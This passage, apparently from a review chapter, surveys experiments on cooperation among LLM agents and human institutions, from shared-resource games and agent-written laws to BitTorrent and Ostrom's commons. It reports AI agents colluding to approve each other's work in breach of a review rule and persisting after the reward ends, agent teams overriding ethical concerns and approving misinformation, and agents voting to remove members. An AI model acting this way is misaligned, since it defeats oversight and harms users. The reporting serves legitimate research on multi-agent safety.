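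The same motive can also lead to opposite results when the resource changes. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model managed electricity for four users who shared an energy reserve. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply running, and the agents couldn't communicate. The reserve refilled fastest at a medium level, so drawing it down below that left less energy for later rounds.

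With all three models tested, the group preserved the reserve as long as total demand did not exceed the reserve's maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents' early requests averaged 21% above it, which suggests that on average they did not try to save. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain this, because the researchers calculated that agents who maximised only their own service, but valued each round at 95% of the one before, would have sustained the reserve. The real agents behaved as if they gave future rounds less weight than that. Caring about the other three would probably not have helped much in the early rounds, when the reserve could still meet everyone's requests and the damage would only come later.

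### Rules that work for selfish agents

Recent models that try to maximise their own points nearly always defect in a social dilemma that they play only once. *CoopEval* tests whether rules can change this while the agents stay selfish. It uses six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. They play four games, which are the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price and both receive the lower one, but the player who named the higher price gives $2 to the other.

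The researchers added one of four kinds of rule to each game.

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round and see a new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's past partners.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their choice to a mediator whose plan they know in advance.
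- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed their own versions and voted on them. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that players earn 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column gives payoffs after models that earned more had become more common.

| Rule | Equal numbers of each model | After selection |
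|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Repetition can make cooperation more rewarding, in the same way that it kept the patient sellers' prices high. The game lasts five rounds on average, so a player earns an average of 10 points if both always cooperate, but only 7 if it defects in the first round and both defect from then on.

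The other rules can also make cooperation the better choice. A mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, but defect for a player that delegates alone. A player that refuses to delegate then earns 1 point instead of 2. A contract could require a lone defector to give its partner 2 points, which leaves the defector with 1.

Theorem 1 of CoopEval generalises these examples. If some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, mediation and contracts each create a new game in which the players can earn that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation also do this if another round is likely enough. But universal defection is still an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate, delegate or accept a contract. The rules therefore allow selfish players to cooperate but don't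 ensure it, and the starting scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.80 even among the rules the theorem covers.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators are easier for models to understand than a long record of other players' behaviour. He also notes that each result applies to one version of a rule. A reputation system with an agreed standard for judging past behaviour might do better.

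### Whether selection favours cooperation

Tewolde describes these rules as "morality-agnostic" because they do not require agents to value the other players' welfare. The results support this for selfish agents. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points, and selection made cooperation more common under the three rules where they could test this. Without a rule, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that had sometimes cooperated.

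However, the rules work only if agents care about their own points. A spiteful player that refuses the mediator in the example gives up 1 point and makes its partner lose 1 point. It could do the same by rejecting a contract. The selection test included no such players, because all six models had the same instruction to act selfishly.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had selfish and public-spirited agents compete directly. They asked three models to write strategies that served either the agent itself or the group, then turn each strategy into a program. The programs played three 20-round games and received only the number of players who had cooperated. The researchers also simulated a population of 512 users, who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds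 of copying. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Public-spirited share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Public-spirited share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selection in large groups favoured selfishness even though these games were repeated, as in one of CoopEval's successful conditions. One reason is that players in larger groups get back less of what they contribute. The public goods game doubles each contribution and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back half of the original amount in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64. Players in a large anonymous group also can't retaliate only against those who defected. And the games had a fixed length, whereas players in CoopEval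 never knew which round would be the last. Willis and colleagues did not test mediators or contracts, which might have helped.

In the collective-risk game, poor coordination was a problem as well as selfishness. Everyone gains 2 points if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1 point. If exactly half contribute, even a selfish contributor has no reason to stop, because the group would lose the benefit and she would get 1 point instead of 2. But 64 players who can't talk have trouble settling on which 32 should contribute. The large groups' welfare of 23% is about what they would get if nobody ever contributed. Public-spirited agents made the opposite mistake and often contributed when enough others already had.

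Willis and colleagues also tested fixed mixtures of public-spirited and selfish strategies. In the public goods game, welfare among Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini strategies dropped sharply when the public-spirited share fell to about 40%. Like human conditional cooperators, most public-spirited strategies stopped cooperating when too few others cooperated. Welfare stayed fairly high among Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite strategies even when all of them were selfish.

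### When agents write their own laws

In some versions of Rehm's lake, the agents could also make laws. Any agent could propose one as a short program that set catch limits, imposed fines, moved savings between agents or removed a member. A checker tested the proposal on a copy of the lake, the agents voted, and any law that won a majority then applied automatically in every round. The table shows how often groups got through twelve rounds without anyone starving.

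| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough fish for everyone | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks, with just enough fish over the whole game | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks until it can't feed five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons (*p* = 0.21). But voting on a rule may help even when members have to enforce it themselves. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, agents chose whether to punish anyone who broke the shared fishing policy. Groups that voted on this policy but couldn't see other agents' results lasted 27 rounds on average, compared with 16 for groups that had neither a vote nor information about others.

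In the harshest lake, the supply eventually fell to 28 fish a round, exactly enough for four of the five agents. The agents could write a law to remove one member, so the incomplete-contracts theorem doesn't explain the failure here. But of the 118 removal laws whose previews named the agents to be removed, 91 would have removed two or more at once, and only one of those 91 passed. It removed four agents, including its author, and that run was the only one of 40 in which nobody starved. The run counts as a success because the measure doesn't include deliberate removal as starvation.

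Rehm tried three changes in this lake. Giving the group a treasury of 100 fish raised the success rate to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs. The treasury could cover the final shortfall of 7 fish a round for fourteen rounds, so most groups failed to use it well enough. Letting agents reason longer also raised the success rate to 27.5%, but every successful group removed members. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the rate to 15%, an increase that could be due to chance.

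### Changing the motive or only the wording

Because all the motives in these experiments came from prompts, what looks like a change of motive might be only a reaction to a particular word. Willis and colleagues guarded against this by using four words for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for one and "selfish" and "opportunistic" for the other. With one exception, each word produced strategies more like those for other words with the same attitude than like those for the opposite attitude. But models interpreted the attitudes differently. In the public goods game, Claude's public-spirited strategies cooperated in 68% of the situations tested and Gemini's in only 39%.

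Rehm tested motive and wording separately by asking agents to vote on a fixed law that removed one member. In some votes, the agents also got a short note on what to care about. Without a note, 34% of agents voted for their own removal when the lake couldn't feed everyone. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Across all conditions, the duty note made agents only slightly more willing to remove somebody else.

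A second experiment tested a different removal law and did not change the agents' motives. When the removal would happen immediately and the ballot named the victim, 8% voted for it, compared with 55% when the removal would happen in a later round and the ballot showed no victim. Delay seems to matter more than anonymity, since 15% voted for an immediate removal when the ballot described the victim only as "1 agent".

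Many agents noticed what the delayed law would do and still voted for it. When they saw a one-sentence summary of the law, two thirds mentioned the removal in explaining their votes, and 74% voted for the law. When they saw the full program instead, 80% mentioned the removal and 35% voted for the law, compared with 4% who voted for an immediate removal after seeing its program.

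## AI teams with faulty, stubborn or misaligned members

The sellers and fishing agents described above could gain at one another's expense. Many AI agents instead work in teams that share one task, such as writing a program or answering a question, so no member gains by letting the others down. Such a team can still fail if a member makes mistakes, refuses to change its mind or ignores a team rule.

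### Members that make mistakes

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compares how three team structures performed after researchers introduced mistakes into some members' work. Teams with a hierarchy, where one agent directs two others that talk to each other, lost the least performance, with a drop of 5.5% compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two structures. The researchers also let members challenge one another's work and added an agent to review messages, which corrected up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

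A hierarchy probably helps because the two workers can catch each other's mistakes. It presumably helps less if the faulty member is in charge. Mistakes are easier to deal with than bad motives, since a member that wanted the team to fail could choose errors a reviewer would probably miss.

*ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger teams whose members failed at random. Each agent answered a question, read the answers of the agents it was linked to, and revised its own. After three rounds, the team took a majority vote. In every round, each agent had a fixed chance of giving a random answer instead of its real one. The researchers tested chances from 0% to 100%, divided the team's accuracy at each level by its accuracy without failures, and averaged the results.

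Teams with more members and more links generally did better. On hard maths problems, the researchers' own designs scored 0.81 with 10 agents and 10 links, and 0.86 with 20 agents and 40 links. A team that kept its full accuracy until every member failed would score about 0.9, so these teams withstood a great deal of failure. Even with equal numbers of agents and links, a hierarchical network did better than one centred on a single agent.

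The teams did this well partly because random errors rarely coincide. Suppose ten agents answer a question with ten options, and seven of them fail. If the seven answer at random, their votes will usually scatter, and the three working agents' answer will get the most votes. If all seven want the same wrong answer, it wins seven to three. As with majority rule, most of the protection comes from members making their errors independently, so these scores are weak evidence of how a team would do if its members shared a bad motive.

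Some designers give agents opposing roles, much as Madison wanted officials to resist one another. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's commercial system in which some agents plan the work, others carry it out, and critics can veto the result. By the company's own assessment, the team caught over 90% of errors before users saw them, at an extra cost of 38.6%. The veto protects only against faulty work, since a critic that rejected everything could stop the team.

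### Six malicious members in seven

In the Byzantine generals problem, the generals can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of them are traitors. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, claim that teams of LLM agents can keep working far beyond this limit, even when six of their seven members are malicious. In their first experiment, teams with six malicious members correctly answered 70% to 90% of maths questions and 10% to 90% of safety questions, depending on which members could talk to each other.

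However, the "malicious" agents differed from the honest one in skill, not motive. They had the same instructions to answer helpfully but ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o-mini. Each test used only ten questions, which the researchers chose because strong models tend to get them right and weak ones wrong. Yet at least 63% of all the agents' first answers to the maths questions were correct. Even if the honest agent got every question right, more than half of the malicious agents' first answers must have been right too, so the gap in skill was smaller than the researchers intended.

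In a second experiment, agents adopted answers from more confident neighbours. The researchers estimated each agent's confidence from activity inside its model. Only the honest agent was right at first, but the team's final decision was correct on every question. The correct answer spread from the honest agent to its direct neighbours and no further. All seven agents ended up right when the honest one could talk to everyone, compared with three in a chain where it had two neighbours, and two when it was at the edge of a star and could talk only to the centre.

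This works because the weaker agents were willing to copy a better answer. An agent that wanted the team to fail would refuse to copy it, and could claim to be certain of its own answer if the team relied on stated confidence. Even without such an agent, teams that relied on stated confidence got only 20% to 40% of the safety questions right.

A team of seven could succeed with six malicious members without contradicting the one-third limit, provided that its answers are easy to check. Suppose the agents have to decide whether 8,051 is prime, and six of them lie and say it is. The seventh only has to point out that 83 × 97 = 8,051, which anyone can check by multiplying. A loyal lieutenant can't check the commander's order this way, because the order was whatever the commander decided, and the lieutenant can only compare what other people tell him about it.

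The limit also concerns whether loyal members can be sure of agreeing with one another, which is trivial when only one member is loyal. It still applies when several honest agents must agree on something none of them can check, such as what an absent user asked for. Whoever receives the team's answer also has to check it by doing the multiplication, because if she only counts votes, she will accept the six liars' answer.

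### Stubborn members and lasting changes of opinion

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 50 agents to find out how many stubborn agents it takes to change a group's opinion. All the agents ran on the same model and chose between two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, one agent saw every other agent's opinion and then chose its own. The agents had no memory and exchanged no arguments.

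The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. In almost every case, two numbers were enough to describe how the agents chose. One is the strength of conformity, β, and the other is the model's own leaning towards one of the opinions, *h*. If *m* is the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B, an agent chooses A with probability

½ × [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))],

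where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The table gives an example with fairly strong conformity (β = 2) and a slight leaning towards A (*h* = 0.1).

| Share of the group that supports B | Chance that the next agent chooses B |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 77% |
| 90% | 94% |

Support for B tends to shrink when the chance in the second column is lower than the share in the first, and to grow when it is higher. A group that starts with less than 60% support for B therefore ends up almost entirely at A, and one that starts above 60% ends up almost entirely at B. Both results are stable, even though every agent leans towards A. If the leaning were above about 0.27, the group would return to A from any starting point.

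Suppose 50 agents support A and some stubborn supporters of B join them. Leaving chance aside, more than four fifths of the original group would still support A if 14 stubborn agents joined, but about 97% would switch to B if 15 did. If the 15 then left, the remaining agents would keep choosing B, even with no memory of the stubborn ones, because each would still see a large majority for B. Reversing the change would take about six stubborn supporters of A.

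In simulations on a question about gender and biological sex, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, and the new opinion remained after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present. In some cases, the number of stubborn agents needed was less than a tenth of the group's size. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a group can get stuck on the opinion its model leans against for more than 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT.

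In the averaging groups described earlier, a single stubborn member eventually moved everyone. The AI teams resist a few stubborn members almost completely, but shift suddenly when there are enough of them. Differences between models may also help explain why the extremists in the simulated election moved some populations much further than another.

These agents had little information besides the majority's opinion, so they may have conformed more than agents with evidence or a task of their own would. De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles on the opinion its model is biased against, which isn't always a bad outcome. The pairs of opinions they tested include harmless ones, such as cats and dogs, and stubborn agents could also move a group away from a harmful opinion. But an operator who tested the agents of a flipped group one at a time would probably find nothing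 wrong, because each agent alone would give its usual answer.

Several stubborn agents that hold the same position form a *committed minority*. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found that populations of LLM agents settle on shared conventions without anyone in charge, and that a committed minority can then impose a different convention on the rest. The populations could also develop a strong preference for one convention even when the agents had shown none individually. As in the village of hunters, following a convention makes sense as long as others follow it, so agents in the majority can switch without making a mistake or wanting anything new.

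### Teams that behave worse than their members

A team can also behave badly when none of its members is faulty or stubborn. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as consultants to businesses. The researchers based these ten tasks on cases in which US government agencies had taken action against companies, such as a lender that had charged some customers more because of their race.

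The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles, and false articles attracted more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In every task, therefore, unethical behavior could improve business results.

The researchers scored the results from 0 to 1 for business success and for ethics. The ethics score measured how well the consultants followed principles published by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and how well the software avoided recommending false articles or missing cases of sepsis. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, for Opus 4.1 and for its successor.

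| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

A language model graded the consultants, but people who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source found a similar gap, giving the teams an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72. Single agents also refused more often to write a proposal, but this explains only about a fifth of the difference.

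Shen and colleagues identify two causes from the transcripts. First, the teams divided up the work. An agent that only had to make financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was ethical, while an agent working alone saw the whole problem. Second, members who noticed a problem failed to correct the rest. When a consultant raised an ethical concern, colleagues ignored it and then stopped emailing that consultant. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

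Dividing up the work leaves gaps much like those in an incomplete contract, but good motives can't fill them here, because an agent with one narrow task often doesn't know what would be best overall.

Simple forms of review did not close the gap, even though reviewers had corrected most errors in the experiments with faulty members. This may be because reviewers usually compare the work with the instructions, so they catch calculation errors but miss violations of ethical constraints that nobody wrote down.

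Shen and colleagues also varied the share of consultants told to ignore ethics. Teams with fewer such members scored higher for ethics and lower for business success. Across 90 different consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, members' motives mattered much more than how the consultancy was organised.

The gap between teams and single agents was also large with Claude Sonnet 4, but the researchers found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams running on GPT-5-Mini often failed to send emails in the right format. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. Better training can therefore make a team behave almost as well as a single agent, though it didn't in the news task.

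### When the first speaker decides

How a team is organised can matter far more when its members decide in turn. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents consider 5,760 invented loan applications. The agents acted as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, each with different priorities. Each agent saw the earlier agents' decisions, and the last agent's decision was final. The researchers compared all 24 possible orders of the agents.

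With a small model, the share of loans approved ranged from 67% to more than 95% depending on the order in which the agents went. The order still mattered with larger models, although Bajaj and colleagues give the range as 14 percentage points in one place and more than 21 in another. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did.

With the larger models, later agents agreed with earlier ones more than 99.9% of the time. This may be partly because four copies of one model would reach the same decision separately. But if the first agent's decision nearly always stands, a change in that agent's motives can affect every loan, and a change in the other three agents' motives will make almost no difference.

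When the agents decide separately, order has no effect. A judge, another copy of the same model, then combined their decisions. With a small model, the judge approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit. Approval rates were nearly equal across ethnic groups, but only because the system had almost stopped distinguishing good credit risks from bad ones. With a model of 70 billion parameters, the judge approved 75% of applicants with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit.

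Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how agents interact and not on the models' size or alignment, but their evidence supports only the claim about interaction. The order of speaking clearly mattered in this task, but so did model size, since only the small judge approved almost everyone. They did not vary how well aligned the models were, so the experiment can't show that alignment makes no difference.

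### Collusion that continues without a reward

The cartels described earlier weakened when one member's motives changed. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether agents stop colluding when the reward for it ends. Two agents checked each other's work and were allowed to approve it only after seeing a complete record. The record was always too long to send, so obeying this rule meant rejecting everything, but approving the work usually earned more points. Many pairs began to approve each other's work, which Cahyono counts as collusion because both agents broke the rule and gained from it.

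Cahyono then took 45 pairs that had begun to collude, 15 for each of three models, and changed one thing at a time across 1,325 runs. The table shows the share of episodes in which both agents approved.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each approval costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
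| The same, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, a new agent replaces one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, a new agent replaces one | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, new agents replace both | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Most agents kept breaking the rule after the reward ended, even though they no longer had a reason to. New pairs that had never received a reward always obeyed it. The 10-point penalty is a weaker test than it looks, because it seems only to have cancelled the 10 points an agent earned by approving sound work. That left the agent with zero, the same as for rejecting sound work. For GPT-6-Luna, the message about the violation had a much larger effect than the lost points.

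Wiping both agents' memory ended the collusion only because the reward had also stopped. While the reward continued, new pairs often learned to collude too (last row). Even without the reward, deleting only part of the memory usually didn't end the collusion.

If there was no reward, replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion. The agent that stayed still approved 56% to 99% of its new partner's work, depending on the model, but the new partner never approved anything. If the reward continued, the new partner often learned to collude too. Even when it ran on a different company's model, it did so within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

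Replacing members would work less well in the opinion groups described above. A newcomer there would see the majority's opinion and probably adopt it, so an operator could replace every member, one at a time, without changing the group's opinion. In Cahyono's pairs, by contrast, the newcomer started by following the written rule, and the bad habit remained only in the memory of the agent that stayed.

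Making the rule possible to follow worked best. Once the agents could send complete records, Cahyono planted faulty work to test whether the colluders would still approve it. They approved it in none of 45 cases with two of the models and in 2 of 45 with Gemini, about as rarely as agents with no memory of colluding. So the colluders still judged whether the work was sound, but they seem to have learned that a summary was good enough when the rule was impossible to follow, and they kept that belief after the reward ended.

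The results come from one kind of task, and Cahyono used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start colluding might stop more easily.

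## Long-running human institutions and open networks

Most of the experiments described so far were short, and researchers chose who took part. Real institutions can run for decades with whoever joins them, but their rules and their members' motives tend to vary together. A country whose officials disapprove of corruption probably also punishes it, so it is hard to tell whether disapproval or punishment keeps corruption low. Diplomatic immunity in New York made it possible to separate the two, because it protected officials from punishment whatever their attitude to corruption.

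### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

Until late 2002, New York could give parking tickets to United Nations diplomats but couldn't make them pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) compares the unpaid tickets of diplomats from 149 countries with an index of corruption in each country. None of the diplomats faced a penalty from the city, so differences in how many tickets they left unpaid came largely from the attitudes they brought with them. The table gives some examples. A higher index means more corruption, and the average is about zero.

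| Country | Corruption index | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Colombia | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

On average, diplomats from a country with Norway's score had about 80% fewer unpaid tickets than those from a country with Nigeria's. The link is loose, as Kuwait and Colombia show, but it held after Fisman and Miguel controlled for national income and region.

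In autumn 2002, the city began taking away the diplomatic number plates of cars with several unpaid tickets. Unpaid tickets fell by more than 98%. Fisman and Miguel found that paid and unpaid tickets together fell by over 90%, so most of the diplomats must have stopped parking illegally.

The proportional link with corruption at home hardly changed. Suppose diplomats from one country had 50 unpaid tickets a year each and those from another had 10. A 98% fall would leave them with 1 and 0.2. The first group would still have five times as many, but the gap would have shrunk from 40 tickets to 0.8. The diplomats' motives still affected their behaviour, but no longer made much difference to parking in New York.

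Good motives also seem to have weakened while there was no penalty. Diplomats collected more tickets the longer they stayed, and the proportional rise was largest among those from the least corrupt countries, who had started with very few. Fisman and Miguel's estimate implies an average rise of about 6% each time a diplomat's stay doubled. They report it as 8.4% a month, but they measured time on a logarithmic scale, so it is not a monthly rate.

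One objection is that corrupt governments may have chosen unusually corrupt diplomats. Fisman and Miguel think this unlikely because all missions look for similar skills, but they could not test it. Some governments may also have punished offenders at home, but the researchers found little press coverage of individual offenders, and diplomats who collected tickets early did not leave New York sooner than others.

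Illegal parking is also unusually easy to control. Anyone can see the offence, and the city that imposed the penalty had no reason to protect the offenders. Enforcement is harder when the people who break the rules also have to enforce them.

### Villages that manage forests and fisheries

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities in that position, which managed their own forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she proposed eight design principles that long-surviving systems seemed to share. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies and recorded whether each principle was present in 77 cases. It split three of the principles in two. The table gives the number of cases in which the community managed its resource successfully.

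| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to what each user contributes | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
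| Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap, local ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small groups organised within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

For each principle, success was more common when it was present, and only the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. Many studies don't mention every principle, so each row covers a different set of cases.

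The result for accountable monitors is among the strongest. It also concerns motives directly, because a guard who gains nothing from a healthy forest has little reason to protect it. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal with paid guards. In one, the users hired, paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards and the users had no say, and by the end of the study people were cutting too much timber.

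In some communities, members monitor one another without relying on anyone's public spirit. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one section of land at a time before moving to the next. This saves water and lets neighbours see anyone who takes too much.

Penalties that start small and rise with repeated or serious offences are probably safer than those in the laboratory punishment experiments, where any player could punish any other for any reason. If the rules define offences, a vengeful member is less able to punish somebody who has done nothing wrong.

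Rules may matter less than the relationships behind them. In a district of Zimbabwe that Frances Cleaver studied, villagers preferred to negotiate agreement about water rather than impose penalties. The village that seemed to manage its water best also stood out for its farming, joint projects and cheerful social events. A community like this might succeed with almost any rules, and might also find it easier to set up the ones on Ostrom's list.

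If so, a change that weakens those relationships could stop the same rules from working. Cox and colleagues cite studies in which closer links to outside markets coincided with less cooperation over irrigation and more overfishing. People who can earn a living elsewhere have less to lose if the shared resource fails. Such a change can affect every member at once, which makes it more dangerous than the arrival of one selfish household.

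### Studying the survivors

Ostrom drew her principles from systems that had lasted, a method that can make an irrelevant rule look important. Suppose 80 out of 100 villages have a rule that makes no difference, and one village in ten survives whether or not it has the rule. A researcher who visits the ten survivors will find the rule in about eight of them. To see that the rule is useless, she would also need to know that 72 of the 90 failed villages had it.

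The review by Cox and colleagues is better evidence because it includes many failures, such as 30 of the 63 cases in the first row of the table. But it can't include communities that collapsed before any researcher arrived. The researchers who studied the cases also usually knew how each one had turned out, so they may have looked harder for missing guards when explaining a failure than when describing a success.

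The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. A study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. The researchers concluded that villagers hired guards because their forests were already in trouble, so the guards may have been helping even though the comparison made them look harmful. Reverse causation could also make a principle look better than it is, for example if a community can afford guards only because its forest is thriving.

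None of these cases directly tests what happens when motives change. A direct test would require replacing some of a village's members while keeping its rules and resource the same.

### Sharing files with strangers

Open computer networks come closer to such a test, because strangers join and leave them all the time. Gnutella, an early network, let people copy files from one another's computers without having to offer any in return. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, sampled its traffic for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared nothing. The top 1% of the computers that shared files sent nearly half of all responses to searches.

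Gnutella could work with so many free riders because copying a file, unlike catching a fish, leaves it available to everyone else. It could therefore withstand selfishness in most members, but not in the few who supplied most of the files. Adar and Huberman warned that free riding might eventually cause such networks to collapse.

BitTorrent, a later file-sharing system, gives users a reason to contribute. Everyone who wants a particular file joins the same group, and the members exchange small blocks of the file until each has all of it (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2007, *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*).

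1. A new user's program asks a server for a random selection of the group's members and connects to them.
2. Every ten seconds, the program checks which members have recently sent it data fastest. It sends data to those members and divides its upload capacity equally among them.
3. The program stops sending to members that have become too slow.
4. It also sends data to two members that it picks at random, changing them every 30 seconds. This gives newcomers something to trade and helps the program find faster partners.
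5. Members who already have the whole file can stay and give blocks away.

This is a form of tit-for-tat, but the exchange doesn't have to be equal. A member only has to send data fast enough to be among a partner's best sources. In the researchers' model, if a member sending each partner 100 kilobytes a second cut this to 15, it would be only 1% less likely to receive data in return. A further cut from 15 to 10 would reduce that chance by roughly 40%. Members with fast connections were therefore giving away far more than they needed to.

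Piatek and colleagues wrote a program called BitTyrant to exploit this. It estimates how much each partner demands and gives back, then favours those that offer the best return. If a partner keeps sending data for three rounds, BitTyrant gives it 10% less. If the partner stops, BitTyrant offers 20% more. The researchers ran BitTyrant alongside an ordinary program in 114 real groups, with the same upload limit for both. BitTyrant was 1.72 times as fast in the median case and at least twice as fast in a quarter of the groups.

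The researchers then ran tests on 350 computers to find out what would happen if everyone used BitTyrant. To their surprise, this more skilful strategy made downloads faster, because members with fast connections put more of their capacity to use early on. These members had been the group's most generous, and downloads slowed when they became selfish and held back any capacity that brought them nothing in return. The average download time for members with slow connections rose from 314 seconds to 733. Even members who could upload at the limit the fast ones had set for themselves took 190 seconds instead of 108.

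Piatek and colleagues conclude that BitTorrent worked well mainly because most people used the software as it came, without trying to cheat. That gave it some protection, since a selfish user had to find and install a different program to act on her selfishness. But it also gave the software's developers a lot of influence. In 2006, 47% of the users the researchers measured had the same program, Azureus. If its developers had added selfish settings to an update, nearly half of the users could have changed their behaviour together.

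People also choose which groups to join and when to leave. David Hales and Simon Patarin argued in 2005 that this choice protects BitTorrent, because groups with many generous members last while selfish groups die out. If they are right, studies of the surviving groups will find a higher proportion of generous people than exists in the population. The same software might then work much less well among people who had no choice about taking part, such as employees whose company required it.

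### What an honest majority guarantees

A user who cheats in a cryptocurrency can gain money, rather than just the faster download she would get by cheating in a file-sharing network. Bitcoin and similar systems record payments in a *blockchain*, a shared record that many computers keep without anyone in charge. *Miners* compete to add the next block of payments by solving a puzzle that takes a huge number of guesses, and the winner receives new coins. A miner with 10% of the network's computing power finds about 10% of the blocks, so she gains nothing by pretending to be a thousand people.

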